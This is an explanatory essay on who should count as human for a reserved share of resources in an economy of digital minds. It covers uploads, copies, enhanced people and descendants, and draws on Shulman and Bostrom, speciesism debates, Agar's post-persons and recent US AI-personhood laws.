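# Who Would Count as Human for a Reserved Share of Resources: Uploads, Copies, Enhanced People and Descendants

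## What is a reserved human share, and why does it need a membership rule?

A reserved human share is a part of total resources, or of total income, that a society sets aside for a defined class of humans. The idea comes from a small literature, mostly by philosophers, on how ordinary people would fare in an economy full of *digital minds*, which are minds that run on computer hardware. Engineers could design a digital mind from scratch or derive it from a human being. An *upload* is a digital mind made by scanning a particular person's brain and emulating it in software, which nobody can do yet. A *copy* is another running instance of an existing mind. Most of the problems with a reserved share arise because copying software takes little more than spare hardware.

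### Why an equal payment runs out

A common proposal for a world where machines do most paid work is a universal basic income, which would tax what the machines produce and pay everybody the same amount. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2020) ask what happens to that plan if digital minds have at least as good a claim to the payment as humans have. They take the possibility seriously because, on principles of non-discrimination they discuss, the material a mind runs on does not by itself settle its moral status. They argue that manufacturers can keep building hardware for as long as its earnings cover its cost, so growth in numbers that would take humans centuries could happen within a fraction of one lifetime. Competition among all these workers would push wages down towards the cost of running a machine, so more minds would need the payment and each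 would receive less.

Suppose a fund pays out 1,000,000 units a year in equal payments. At first the only recipients are 100 humans, who each get 10,000 units and need 1,000 to live. Then 100 digital minds join on equal terms. Each needs 1 unit a year for electricity and hardware, and their number doubles at regular intervals while the fund stays the same size.

| Doublings | Digital minds | Equal payment |
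|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 5,000 |
| 1 | 200 | 3,333 |
| 2 | 400 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 800 | 1,111 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 588 |
| 10 | 102,400 | 9.8 |
| 13 | 819,200 | 1.2 |

Humans drop below subsistence at the fourth doubling. Their hardship does not slow the copying, because 588 units is still 588 times what a digital mind needs. Digital minds run short only at the fourteenth doubling. Putting twice as much money in the fund allows only one more doubling.

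Sending money wherever it does the most good, instead of paying everyone equally, would be worse for humans, because the 1,000 units that keep one human alive for a year would keep a thousand digital minds alive for just as long.

Fairness doesn't seem to require equal payments. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a commentary written for the research group Arb Research, makes this point with disability benefits: few people think it unfair that a state pays more to citizens who need more, so a state could pay humans more than digital minds on the same ground. But paying by need only delays the shortage. If the fund pays each human 1,000 and each digital mind 1, the money lasts through thirteen doublings, whereas with equal payments it ran out after three. Once it runs out, somebody with a valid claim gets less than they need.

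Shulman and Bostrom conclude that avoiding this outcome requires some mixture of favouring humans and restricting how digital minds reproduce. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, point to a loose precedent for the restrictions in rich countries, where people may have as many children as they can and the state steps in when parents fail to provide. That arrangement works because human parents can have only a limited number of children. Limits on copying, though, would have to hold everywhere, and for as long as anyone depended on the payment. A share reserved for humans protects them however many digital minds there are, at least in principle.

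### How soon, and how fast

How long a doubling would take is guesswork, but some informed guesses exist. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including AI researchers, philosophers and professional forecasters. Their definition was narrower than the one above, covering only computer systems capable of subjective experience, with a capacity for welfare at least roughly equal to a typical human's. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that such a system would exist by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100.

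The answers on speed matter more here. Respondents had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system and arrive no later than 2040. They then estimated how long all digital minds together would take to match the welfare capacity of a given number of humans. The median estimates were one year to match a thousand humans, two years for a million, five for a billion and ten for a trillion. Going from a billion to a trillion in five years requires about ten doublings, or one every six months. At that pace, the humans in the example above would have two years.

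There are good reasons not to rely heavily on these figures. Welfare capacity is different from a headcount, since a few very large minds could account for much of it. Some respondents expected far slower growth, which raised the mean estimate for a billion to 89 years even after Caviola and Saad excluded everyone who answered "never". Caviola and Saad also warn that people who already think digital minds are likely or important were probably more willing to take part. The figures therefore support only a modest conclusion, that a good number of people who have thought about the question expect a population explosion on the scale of years, which would happen before an institution that takes a generation to set up was ready.

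Most of them also expected the first digital minds to be machine-learning systems rather than simulated brains. If so, the pressure on a basic income would come first from minds that nobody mistakes for human, and uploads would arrive later and ask to be included.

### The 0.01% compromise

Shulman and Bostrom begin their proposal for sharing the world's resources by comparing three policies. The first gives everything to humans. The second gives everything to digital "super-beneficiaries", minds that turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than any human can. The third gives the super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%.

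Someone who wants the largest possible sum of well-being would rank the split at about 99.99% as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that, from an ordinary human point of view, the split may be more than 90% as good as humans owning everything, because an economy of digital minds would be much richer than today's. Each side gives up little and protects itself against getting nothing. So before anyone knows who will have the power to decide, both sides have a reason to prefer the split, whether because they are unsure what is morally right or because it is a good bargain.

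In the worked example, after thirteen doublings, the 100 humans together receive 122 of the fund's 1,000,000 units. That is about 0.01%, the same share the compromise would reserve, and they are starving. The compromise works only if total resources grow enormously. A 0.01% share would equal the whole present economy once output had grown ten-thousandfold, which takes a little over thirteen doublings. Bostrom and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Robin Hanson that output could double every year, or even every month, after human-level machine intelligence arrives in the form of brain emulations. The wait would be short if that estimate is anywhere near right, but 0.01% would be a terrible deal if growth is much slower.

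The 90% figure is less well supported. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* fairly objects that nobody explains where it comes from. Presumably the reasoning is that extra wealth matters less and less to a person who already has plenty, but the commentary notes that Bostrom had elsewhere doubted this because a very advanced society might invent expensive new ways to be happy. A calculation by Bostrom and colleagues supports the weaker claim that people can live very well on a small share. They imagine an economy in which 5% of world output pays every human $40,000 a year, plus excellent healthcare and much else. Output would have to be 50 to 75 times its 2017 level, or roughly six doublings. Reasonable people will disagree about whether such a life is 90% as good as one with a share in the ownership of everything, because they want different things.

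Shulman and Bostrom think the bargain would be harder to keep than to describe, because humans would soon be a tiny and comparatively slow minority among those who could take their share away. One approach they mention is to create a large majority of contented digital minds who want to uphold the arrangement. It would presumably also help if the arrangement continued to require few resources. The other side accepts the deal because it gives up almost nothing to humans, but the deal would be different if the class of "humans" could grow without limit, with each new member bringing a fresh claim.

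### How much for each person

In a later paper, *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) suggest minimum levels for humanity's share. The one they find easiest to defend is that everybody should have access to at least a "fantastically good life", including the option of "posthuman" development. They think there is a plausible but weaker case for giving everybody at least one quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, assuming no aliens have a claim on it. They find the case weaker still for letting "incumbent humanity" control a significant fraction, for example 10%, of all accessible natural resources and wealth, with broad distribution.

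Bostrom and colleagues estimate that between 10^18 and 10^20 stars are within reach, so a quadrillionth of them would be roughly a thousand to a hundred thousand stars. Giving that share to each of eight billion people would use 0.0008% of the total, less than a tenth of the 0.01% in the compromise. Dividing a tenth of the total equally among the same people would give each person 12,500 times as much.

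These two promises also work differently as membership grows. If each person is guaranteed one quadrillionth of the accessible universe, the total set aside grows with the number of members, leaving less for everybody outside the class. Eight billion members would receive 0.0008% of the universe, and a quadrillion members, about seventeen doublings later, would receive all of it. If incumbent humanity is guaranteed ten percent, the total stays fixed, so new members reduce the share of each existing member. Under both promises, the people who would lose resources to new members have a strong interest in who is admitted.

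### Who the beneficiaries are

The literature is imprecise about who counts as human. Shulman and Bostrom write of "humans", "human incumbents" and "incumbent humanity". In the *Propositions*, the beneficiaries are "everybody", "all of humanity" and, again, "incumbent humanity". Bostrom and colleagues argue that people deserve compensation for the risks of building advanced AI. They want a benefit for everybody "alive at the transition", and add in brackets anyone the transition could harm. Elsewhere in the paper, they mention income guarantees for "all human individuals".

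These phrases would include different people if they were used to allocate stars, even though they are interchangeable in conversation. A girl born thirty years after the transition is a human individual, and the transition could certainly harm her, but she was not alive when it happened. Whether she is an incumbent depends on whether incumbency passes from parent to child. A man who was alive at the transition and then uploads himself may well still be one of "everybody", since Bostrom and Shulman hold that emulation can amount to survival. It's much less clear that he is one of the "humans" whom the compromise distinguishes from digital minds. Bostrom and Shulman also suggest that past generations might count as equal beneficiaries, or should at least get more than 1% of humanity's allocation. Because the dead outnumber the living many times over, counting them equally would give whoever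 represents them control of most of the human share.

None of these authors drafts a membership rule, which is understandable because they were sketching propositions, very tentatively by their own account, rather than writing a statute. The closest thing to a rule is a footnote about voting, not money, in which Bostrom and colleagues consider how to stop people from gaining extra votes by copying themselves.

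People who design actual payments have to be more specific, and 2026 has produced several proposals for sharing AI wealth. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes a Public Wealth Fund that would give a stake to "every citizen", including people with no investments, according to the passage quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. The phrase "every citizen" does not specify a country, and The Decoder noted that the paper deals mostly with the United States while insisting that solutions must eventually be global. In Britain, the MP Liam Byrne has called for a National AI Dividend Fund in *A Piece of the Machine* (2026).

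The most detailed text is the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in June. It would take half the stock of large AI companies into a public fund. His office's press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates that a 5% annual dividend would come to more than $1,000 for "everyone in America". The bill itself provides for payments to "the American people" and a decent standard of living for "every man, woman and child in the United States", and leaves the details to Congress. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), which gave the bill little chance under a Republican majority, described the recipients as taxpayers. These descriptions cover different groups of people. A foreign student in Ohio is in the United States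 but is not, in the usual sense, one of the American people. Limiting payments to taxpayers could exclude young children who are citizens, since they rarely pay income tax. The newsletter Forward Future is more exact, proposing more than $1,200 a month for every citizen and green card holder, adult and child.

The bill's findings cite Alaska, which has paid a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. According to Fortune (2026), residents aged one and over each receive $1,200 for 2026. Residence is a usable membership rule because people join by moving in and leave by moving away, and it is hard to be resident in two places. The newer proposals use citizenship and tax status in a similar way. All of these tests rely on records that governments keep for other reasons, and no registrar has yet had to deal with multiple copies of the same citizen.

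### What a membership rule has to settle

If a fifth of the fund of 1,000,000 units is reserved for the 100 humans, each has an *individual share*, the amount one member receives from the reserved human share, of 2,000 units. Digital minds outside the class can double indefinitely without reducing it. Then one of the 100 humans becomes an upload and starts making copies, and the officials in charge count every copy as a member. After seven doublings there are 128 of this person and 99 other humans, and the individual share is 200,000 divided by 227, or 881 units. The other 99 are below subsistence again. This is *dilution*, the fall in each existing individual share when new members draw on the same pool. Reserving a share for a class prevents dilution only by those outside it.

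A *membership rule* has to deal with this. It needs a starting list of who is in the class on the day the share is created, and it must say what evidence proves membership. It also has to cover entry. Children are the obvious candidates, but copies and uploads will apply too, and perhaps digital minds with no human past who have lived among humans for years. Finally, it has to cover exit, which is less obvious but just as important. Death presumably ends membership, though someone must then decide whether the share goes to heirs or back to the pool. Members may also leave by renouncing membership or by changing so much that the word "human" no longer fits.

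Finally, the rule has to settle how the pool is divided as the number of members changes. Suppose two members have a baby. If everyone's share adjusts equally, each of the 101 members gets 1,980, and 98 people who had no part in the decision lose 20 units each. If the parents instead divide their own 4,000 with the child, the three of them have 1,333 each and the other members' shares stay the same. The fund could also grant the child a full 2,000 by taking it from the digital minds outside, which is what a guaranteed amount per person implies. This choice affects how much the rule's other parts matter, because admitting a newcomer is a much smaller matter when the newcomer's share comes from whoever made them.

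The worked examples below assume a fixed pool. A real pool would probably grow, perhaps enormously, but individual shares would still fall if membership grew faster than it did.

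## Should membership depend on biology or on what a being can do?

When a society first creates a reserved human share, almost everyone with a claim to it will be a living member of *Homo sapiens*, so a list of names would be enough to define membership. Explaining why those people qualify is harder, and the reason determines who can join later. They might qualify because they belong to the human species, descend from humans, have certain mental capacities, or have ties to other members. They might also qualify because they cannot multiply quickly, which puts them at risk in a world of digital minds.

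All five criteria admit an ordinary human adult. They disagree about other candidates:

| Criterion | Newborn baby | Adult with a severe cognitive disability from birth | Upload of a member | AI designed from scratch, with a mind like a human adult's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species membership | Yes | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Human descent | Yes | Yes | Arguably | No |
| Mental capacities | No, unless potential counts | Perhaps not | Yes | Yes |
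| Social ties | Yes | Yes | Usually | If people live or work with it |
| Slow reproduction | Yes | Yes | No | No |

### What each criterion has going for it

The biggest advantage of species membership as a criterion is that nobody has to earn it. A baby and a professor qualify on the same terms, a biological sample settles most disputes, and no official decides whose mind is good enough. The criterion excludes every digital mind, and probably uploads too, since they have no cells. Its weakness is that it's hard to explain why species should matter in itself.

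Under a descent rule, membership depends on where a being came from. The children of members qualify however much engineers alter them, and an upload has at least an arguable claim, since it derives from a particular human. An AI designed from scratch doesn't qualify, even if its mind is just like a person's. One argument for this rule is that people already use descent to pass on much of what they hold in common. Citizenship and inheritance often follow parentage, and some Native nations in the United States use blood quantum, a required minimum fraction of recorded ancestry. But descent is harder to define for machines, since somebody will surely argue that a system trained on humanity's collected writings is descended from humanity.

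People usually cite mental capacities, such as reasoning and self-awareness, to explain why killing a person is worse than killing a sheep. A membership test based on these capacities would admit every sufficiently capable digital mind, which would remove the protection against dilution. It would also exclude newborns and perhaps some disabled adults. Counting potential would include newborns, but Bostrom and Shulman point out that an AI might have the potential to become a "supermind", which could raise its status even more. They don't count every technical possibility as potential. Boulders would not gain a claim if engineers learned to turn one into a superintelligence, but an AI that needs only the removal of a safety limit is a much better candidate.

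The argument from social ties starts from the fact that parents put their own children first and states spend more on their citizens than on poorer foreigners. Shulman and Bostrom think that defending these habits requires a principle that allows more consideration for members of one's own community than for remote strangers. But they see that this principle would not exclude digital minds, because some of them will work as administrators, advisers, factory workers or personal assistants. A woman in Ohio who depends every day on an AI that manages her medicines and knows her family would have closer ties to it than to a farmer in Laos she has never dealt with. A share for all humanity has to include the farmer, so it cannot rest on ties of this kind unless it also includes the AI. Companies could also create such ties by selling AI companions.

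Slow reproduction is the criterion that best fits the purpose of the share. The danger is that fast copying would dilute the share, so the rule can exclude fast copiers without claiming that they matter less. Slow reproduction can't be the only test, because tortoises also reproduce slowly. It would have to be added to one of the other criteria.

### The non-discrimination principles

*Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* defines a being as having *moral status* if its interests matter morally for its own sake. Shulman and Bostrom test arrangements between humans and digital minds against two principles that Bostrom had earlier set out with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Under the *Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination*, two beings have the same moral status if they function identically, have the same conscious experience, and differ only in the material they run on. Under the *Principle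 of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination*, two beings also have the same moral status if they differ only in how they came into existence.

Suppose a member uploads herself, and the upload thinks and feels exactly as she did. By the first principle, the upload has the moral status she had. A species rule would still refuse it a share, which would break the principle if the legislature's reason were that biological people's interests count for more. A descent rule would likewise break the ontogeny principle if it gave a designed mind lower moral status than an identical mind with human parents. But the principles concern moral status, and a legislature might have other reasons for reserving money for humans.

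Bostrom and Shulman insist that beings with equal moral status may still be treated differently. A hospital may give a life-saving treatment to a younger patient because she will benefit from it for longer, without implying that an older patient matters less. People also have special obligations to their families and to anyone they have made promises to. Laws can be unequal for practical reasons too. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a state might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, so that nobody gains by making them. They also suggest that digital minds may need different rules on reproduction because they are so easy to copy.

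Bostrom and Shulman treat easy copying as something a substrate makes possible, which can justify a special rule without changing moral status. Their approach is better than arguing that the substrate principle doesn't cover the upload and the woman because somebody could duplicate the upload in an afternoon, so the two don't function identically. Every digital mind can be copied that easily, so under that argument the principle would never apply to any of them.

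Because a being's status doesn't settle how it should be treated, a legislature has a lot of discretion, perhaps too much. A government that simply dislikes digital minds can usually find a respectable practical reason to treat them worse. The argument for paying humans more because they need more can also favor digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom expect owners to delete obsolete digital minds and replace them with newer ones, so a mature mind capable of a very long life might get only a short one, which would give it a strong claim to resources too.

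Bostrom and Shulman mention two possible exceptions to the substrate principle. One comes from the philosopher Mary Ann Warren, who holds that relationships can raise a being's status above what its own capacities would justify, as they do for babies and pets. The other comes from Shelly Kagan, whose view is one of the main defences of treating humans as special.

### Is favouring humans a prejudice?

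The charge that a biological test is a prejudice comes mainly from the animal movement. In *Animal Liberation* (1975), as *Science and Speciesism* recounts, Peter Singer took up the word *speciesism*, which he credited to Richard Ryder, for a bias towards the interests of one's own species and against those of others. Singer was writing about animals, but Shulman and Bostrom extend the worry to digital minds and ask whether discriminating against them would be akin to a doctrine of racial supremacy. They note that the oppression of many groups once had respectable defenders.

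They leave that question open but offer some reassurance. Digital minds could differ from one another more than a human mind differs from a cat's, and having different duties towards a very different being need not be bigotry. This reassurance doesn't cover excluding uploads, because they are so similar to biological people. The comparison with racism is therefore a much bigger problem for a rule that excludes uploads than for one that excludes, say, an automated warehouse scheduler.

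Bernard Williams thought that the whole comparison was a mistake. According to a summary of his lecture in the University of Oregon's *The Human Prejudice*, he traced it to "a deep misconception" that projects human attitudes onto the universe. The idea is roughly that the universe doesn't rank creatures by importance, so people who favour humans are acting on a human outlook, not getting the universe's ranking wrong. *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of notes on the essay, makes what looks like a good objection. The critics don't need the universe's point of view either, because someone can judge from a human point of view that humans are not more important than other creatures.

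In *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Grau (2016) defends Williams against several further objections from the philosopher Julian Savulescu. One is that species membership is arbitrary. Another is that Williams relies on a disputed theory that people have a reason to do something only if it connects with what they already care about.

Even if Williams is right, his argument is of limited use here. If humans may side with humans, then by the same logic digital minds may side with digital minds. The 99.99% to 0.01% compromise needs both groups to agree, and his argument gives digital minds no reason to do so.

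Kagan (2016) had long found Singer's charge of speciesism compelling, but in *What's wrong with speciesism?* he explains that he came to think Singer had not shown speciesism to be a mere prejudice. He also argues that most people aren't speciesists but hold a view he calls *modal personism*, which gives extra weight to persons (roughly, rational and self-aware beings) and to individuals who might have been persons. On this view, a man whose brain was damaged at birth gets extra weight because he could have been a person, whereas a sheep could not. The view less clearly covers people whose disability is genetic, because someone with different genes might have been a different individual. Kagan isn't confident that modal personism can survive criticism.

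In *Why Speciesism is Wrong* (2016), Singer mainly objected that Kagan had misconstrued his argument against speciesism and the principle behind it, that similar interests deserve equal consideration whoever has them. Kagan had also suggested that someone's interests count for more if typical adults of their species are persons. Singer accepted that this view is not speciesism, but objected that Kagan seemed unaware that natural law theorists commonly defend it, though an extensive critical literature on it already exists.

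Modal personism explains why a human with a severe cognitive disability belongs in the class, but not why a digital mind should be excluded. An upload that can reason and is self-aware is already a person. One that can barely think because the scan went badly might still have been a person, which is enough under modal personism.

S. Matthew Liao proposed a more biological test, under which having the genetic basis for moral agency (the genes that underlie an ability to act for moral reasons) is enough to give a being rights. Nearly all humans pass, including babies, and he argues that the test isn't speciesist because another species with such genes would pass too. Grau objected that the test leaves out some humans and lets in beings that intuitively don't deserve rights. He also thought that such genes are valuable only for what they lead to. In *The Genetic Account of Moral Status* (2012),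 Liao argues that these objections fail and criticises Grau's own defence of speciesism.

An upload has no genes, so it can't pass Liao's test. But the test is only one way of qualifying, and an upload that already acts for moral reasons has the capacity that the genes are a basis for. It would be strange to count a being for having the genetic basis of that capacity but not for having the capacity itself.

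So the philosophers' defences of humanity protect vulnerable humans fairly well but are poor at excluding human-like machines. A more modest defence doesn't depend on humans having higher status. Shulman and Bostrom observe that people commonly accept the cost of protecting minorities with expensive needs, such as the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British Royal Family. Membership of the last two groups depends on species and on descent or marriage, and people can support protecting them without thinking that their members matter more than others. On this view, a society could reserve a share for biological humans because it wants them to go on existing and flourishing. It would still owe uploads decent treatment, and perhaps a share of some other kind.

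### A baby every few minutes

Shulman and Bostrom suggest checking any rule for digital minds by asking whether people would accept it for non-digital minds in similar circumstances. They imagine humans who can pour garden debris into a biochemical reactor and have a baby every few minutes. At least some people would do this on a huge scale without the means to support the children, and the welfare system would soon go bankrupt. Shulman and Bostrom think societies would probably respond by limiting how fast people could reproduce.

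Biological membership rules protect the reserved pool today only because humans reproduce slowly. In the earlier example, 100 humans share 200,000 units a year, and each needs 1,000 to live. If one member started a reactor that produced a baby every five minutes, a species rule and a descent rule would both admit all the babies, because they are *Homo sapiens* and have a human parent. After eight hours and twenty minutes there would be 100 babies, and each member's share would have fallen from 2,000 units to the 1,000 needed to live. By the end of the first day, the class would have 388 members with 515 units each.

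Digital copying would be worse because a copied adult mind can start making more copies at once, so the number of members can keep doubling. The babies need years of care before they can run reactors of their own, so a single reactor adds members at a steady rate.

Shulman and Bostrom offer two remedies. A state could require prospective parents to post a bond large enough to meet the child's needs, or it could issue a limited number of permits. The two would work very differently in a population that includes both humans and digital minds. If the bond had to cover eighteen years of subsistence, it would be 18,000 units for a human child, and a member who saves 1,000 a year would need eighteen years to raise it. A digital mind that lives on 1 unit a year could post a bond for a copy with 18 units. If it drew a full individual share, it could afford about 111 copies a year. The bond would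 cover those copies' subsistence but would not protect the pool if each of them also became a member. A quota of permits would limit both kinds of parent equally.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that if people could duplicate themselves, anyone who made a copy might have to share their vote with it, so that nobody could win an election by making copies. Money could be split between them in the same way.

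The example makes a good case that copying capacity is a fair ground for a separate rule. People who would accept limits on humans with reactors can't call it bigotry to place the same limits on digital minds that reproduce as fast. Somebody who believes that the state must never restrict human reproduction will reject the limits on humans too, but I suspect few people would keep that belief for long after considering the reactor example.

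But the example justifies only a rule about new members. Nobody in it proposes to take citizenship away from the reactor's owner, let alone from a neighbour who owns one and leaves it unused. The limits apply to what people do with the machine. By the same reasoning, the ability to copy oneself is a reason to control copying and to decide what copies receive, but it is not a good reason to deny a share to a being that has never made a copy and would otherwise qualify.

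### Could a digital mind qualify by giving up copying?

If fast copying is the only objection to including a digital mind, a mind that gives it up removes that objection. Such a mind would also share a risk with humans. Shulman and Bostrom note that falling wages could leave both humans and obsolete digital minds with too little to survive on, and a mind that has promised not to copy itself would face a growing number of competitors, just as humans would.

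The pledge would need some means of enforcement. Bostrom and Shulman think that technology for modifying minds could make promises stable, so a digital mind might be able to bind itself more firmly than any human can. They also suggest that a digital mind could inspect private computers without leaking secrets if it then forgot everything except whether it had found a crime. But a thief, an employer or a hostile government could copy a mind that has made the pledge without its consent, which Bostrom and Shulman compare to kidnapping. A workable pledge would therefore have to bind whoever holds the mind's files, and say that an unauthorised copy brings no new share.

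Consent is also a problem, because a developer could build minds that gladly promise anything. Bostrom and Shulman warn that engineered consent is an unreliable safeguard. *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”*, a critical essay, argues that human ideas about rights and consent developed among creatures with evolved drives and may fit other minds badly. Giving up copies might be a great sacrifice for a mind that was rewarded in training for spreading, but mean nothing to another mind.

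A more serious loophole is that the pledge limits copying but not the creation of new minds. A company could design a million different minds, each of which sincerely promises never to copy itself and keeps its word. If all of them joined the pool of 200,000 units, every member would receive about 0.2 units, too little even for the machines. Closing the loophole requires a cap on admissions or a restriction on who may create candidates, and that limit would then protect the pool more than the pledge does.

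With a cap in place, admitting digital minds could reduce each human's share only slightly. If 100 digital minds joined on equal terms, each human's share would fall from 2,000 units to 1,000, but if each digital mind received only the 1 unit it needs, each human would keep 1,999.

A total ban on copying would also be harsher than any limit on the human members, who may have children. A pledge to reproduce no faster than humans do, or to support any copies from their maker's share, would be fairer. It is hard to see a principled objection to admitting an upload on those terms. An AI designed from scratch would still need a positive reason to belong, because doing no harm to the fund would not entitle it to a share.

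### Where the law draws the line

American legislators have been writing bills that distinguish people from machines since 2022, though not to divide up money. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts bills in twelve states that would deny AI legal personhood (the capacity to hold rights and duties) or declare it incapable of consciousness. Four have become law, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. The early bills were mostly a reaction to campaigns for the rights of rivers and animals. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* lists religion, child safety and fear that companies will blame their software for harms among the later motives. If a legislature created a share of resources reserved for humans, it might well borrow its definitions from laws like these.

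Idaho's 2022 statute does not define a human, but it denies personhood to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects". The first draft had "animals" instead of "nonhuman animals". Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, reports that the sponsor added "nonhuman" within days, apparently after realising that humans are animals, and also added a sentence to protect corporations.

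The Utah Legislature's *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* (2024) defines a "human being" biologically, as a member of the species *Homo sapiens*. The definition has little effect, however, because the phrase appears only in the last of eleven categories excluded from legal personhood, which covers other living things. Artificial intelligence is a separate category with no definition, so a Utah court would have to decide whether an uploaded person was an artificial intelligence, an inanimate object or still the same individual. According to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri copy Utah's list and definitions, and an animal-rights group has challenged the Utah law in court.

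North Dakota may not belong in the group. AI Frontiers counts the state's 2023 law as a ban, but Liebman notes that legislators removed the prohibition before passing the bill and left only a general definition of "person" for interpreting other statutes.

Tennessee came closest to a full definition. As filed, *Tennessee Senate Bill SB0837* (2025) defined both "human being" and "natural person" as an individual living member of *Homo sapiens*, and it counted embryos as human beings from fertilisation. It also defined "life" partly by the capacity for reproduction, and then had to exclude software by name. The state Senate dropped all these definitions on April 6, 2026, according to the summary of *SB 837*. The version that became law later that month only excludes artificial intelligence, algorithms, software programs, computer hardware and any type of machine from the meaning of "person".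 An upload is a software program, so on a plain reading the law already excludes it.

A pending bill in Ohio would do the same. *Ohio House Bill 469* defines AI as any software, machine or system that can simulate humanlike cognitive functions, a definition that seems to fit an upload. The bill would declare AI systems nonsentient for all legal purposes and bar them from being anyone's spouse, according to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission's official analysis, *H.B. 469*. A married person who uploaded could therefore lose both legal personhood and the marriage. The sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, rejects any test based on abilities. In remarks that AI Frontiers quotes, he said that "it makes no difference the ability of a donkey to speak", because a talking donkey would still not be human.

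Both AI Frontiers and Liebman warn that someone could create huge numbers of digital persons to swing elections, and Liebman adds that they could drain material resources. AI Frontiers prefers narrow bans, such as one on AI voting. The Idaho, Utah and Tennessee laws don't mention copying, so a digital mind that could not be copied would have no better claim under them than one that makes many copies of itself.

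## Can a person be enhanced so far that membership ends?

A member can change greatly without dying or making a copy. Suppose one of the 100 people who share the pool of 200,000 units gets a memory implant at forty, at fifty starts a treatment that stops ageing, and later replaces her failing neurons with electronic devices, a few at a time. Her friends never doubt that she is the same person, but by the end she may have more in common with a digital mind than with the other 99 members. A membership rule must determine whether she still gets her 2,000 units a year and, if not, when the payments should have stopped.

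### Which enhancements affect the reasons for the share

An enhancement bears on membership if it changes one of the facts that justify the share, which are that biological humans are vulnerable, need a lot of resources to stay alive and reproduce slowly. How impressive the enhancement is doesn't matter. *Weak transhumanism*, a paper on what makes an enhancement radical, describes someone who can run at 100 miles an hour but is ordinary in every other way. The enhancement is radical, but it gives no serious reason to think the runner's moral status has changed. The runner would also need at least as much food as before.

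Most gene editing would not change the reasons for the share. A woman with edited genes for memory or disease resistance still has a body that needs food and shelter, and a pregnancy still takes her nine months. Many edits would only give people gene variants that others already have by luck.

Longer lives don't reduce what each person needs, but they can increase the number of people sharing the pool. If members live for 80 years, 1.25 births a year keep their number at 100. If they live for 800 years and the birth rate stays the same, their number eventually reaches 1,000 and each share falls to 200 units, a fifth of what a person needs. Living longer doesn't make anyone less human, so age would be a poor reason to end membership. A limit on births, or on the total each member can draw in a lifetime, would address the shortage directly.

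Brain implants mainly affect how vulnerable a member is. The National Humanities Center's *Enhancing Moral Status?* (2011) noted that people were already controlling computers with their brain states. Later devices might make a member much better at earning a living or much harder to frighten, but her body would still need as many resources as before. Gradually replacing her neurons would change the most, because she could eventually live without a body and somebody could copy her mind.

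### Agar's stronger claimants

The philosopher Nicholas Agar has a different reason for treating enhanced people separately: their claims might be stronger than everyone else's. His book *Humanity's End* (2010) criticises four advocates of radical enhancement. Penguin Random House's description mentions the risk of a "tyranny of posthumans over humans" if only some people enhance themselves. Shulman and Bostrom cite the book for the less obvious danger that beings with higher moral status, more power or a greater capacity for well-being might have the dominant claim to scarce resources, which gives humans a reason not to create them.

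Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, develops this second danger by assuming that there is no tyranny. He imagines *post-persons*, beings with higher moral status than persons, who treat ordinary people exactly as they deserve, yet ordinary people still lose. Humans experiment on rhesus monkeys to find treatments for Parkinson's disease, and a monkey with the disease isn't treated before a human patient. Agar expects that post-persons would similarly be permitted to sacrifice ordinary people for large benefits, and to help them only after meeting all of the post-persons' needs. He argues that nobody has a duty to create such needy beings, so it is better not to.

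*Could it be permissible to prevent the existence of morally enhanced people?* objects that *Humanity's End* overlooks the difference between permissible and impermissible harm. Only impermissible harm would give humans a reason to prevent enhanced people from existing, and morally enhanced people are unlikely to cause it. Agar's 2012 paper has an answer. Ordinary people could not complain if post-persons justifiably sacrificed them, but they could complain about the earlier decision to create post-persons.

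If officials divided the pool according to the strength of each member's claim, Agar's post-person could exhaust it while remaining a member. Equal individual shares prevent this, because she gets 2,000 units like everyone else. Agar's argument therefore supports a fixed equal division at least as well as it supports expulsion. It would also be perverse to leave her with nothing because her claim is unusually strong. If she leaves the human class, she should be able to draw on the resources that the compromise gives to digital minds, since the rule would otherwise just take away her income.

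### Can anyone have a higher status than a person?

Allen Buchanan, the philosopher Agar was answering, doubts that post-persons are possible. In his view, a person is a being that can reason about what to do, hold others accountable and be held accountable. He also holds that everyone with these abilities has the same moral status, however well they use them. People already differ widely in how well they reason, and few would say that better reasoners count for more. Buchanan expects enhancement to produce more capable persons, and he is unconvinced by claims of a higher moral status that nobody can describe.

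Agar replies using Thomas Douglas's distinction between *strong* and *weak* thresholds. Above a strong threshold, no further improvement changes a person's status. Above a weak one, moderate improvements don't change it, but very large ones might. The threshold for a language school's intermediate class is weak, because students in the class vary a good deal but one who improves enough still moves to the advanced class. The equal status of today's humans is consistent with either kind of threshold.

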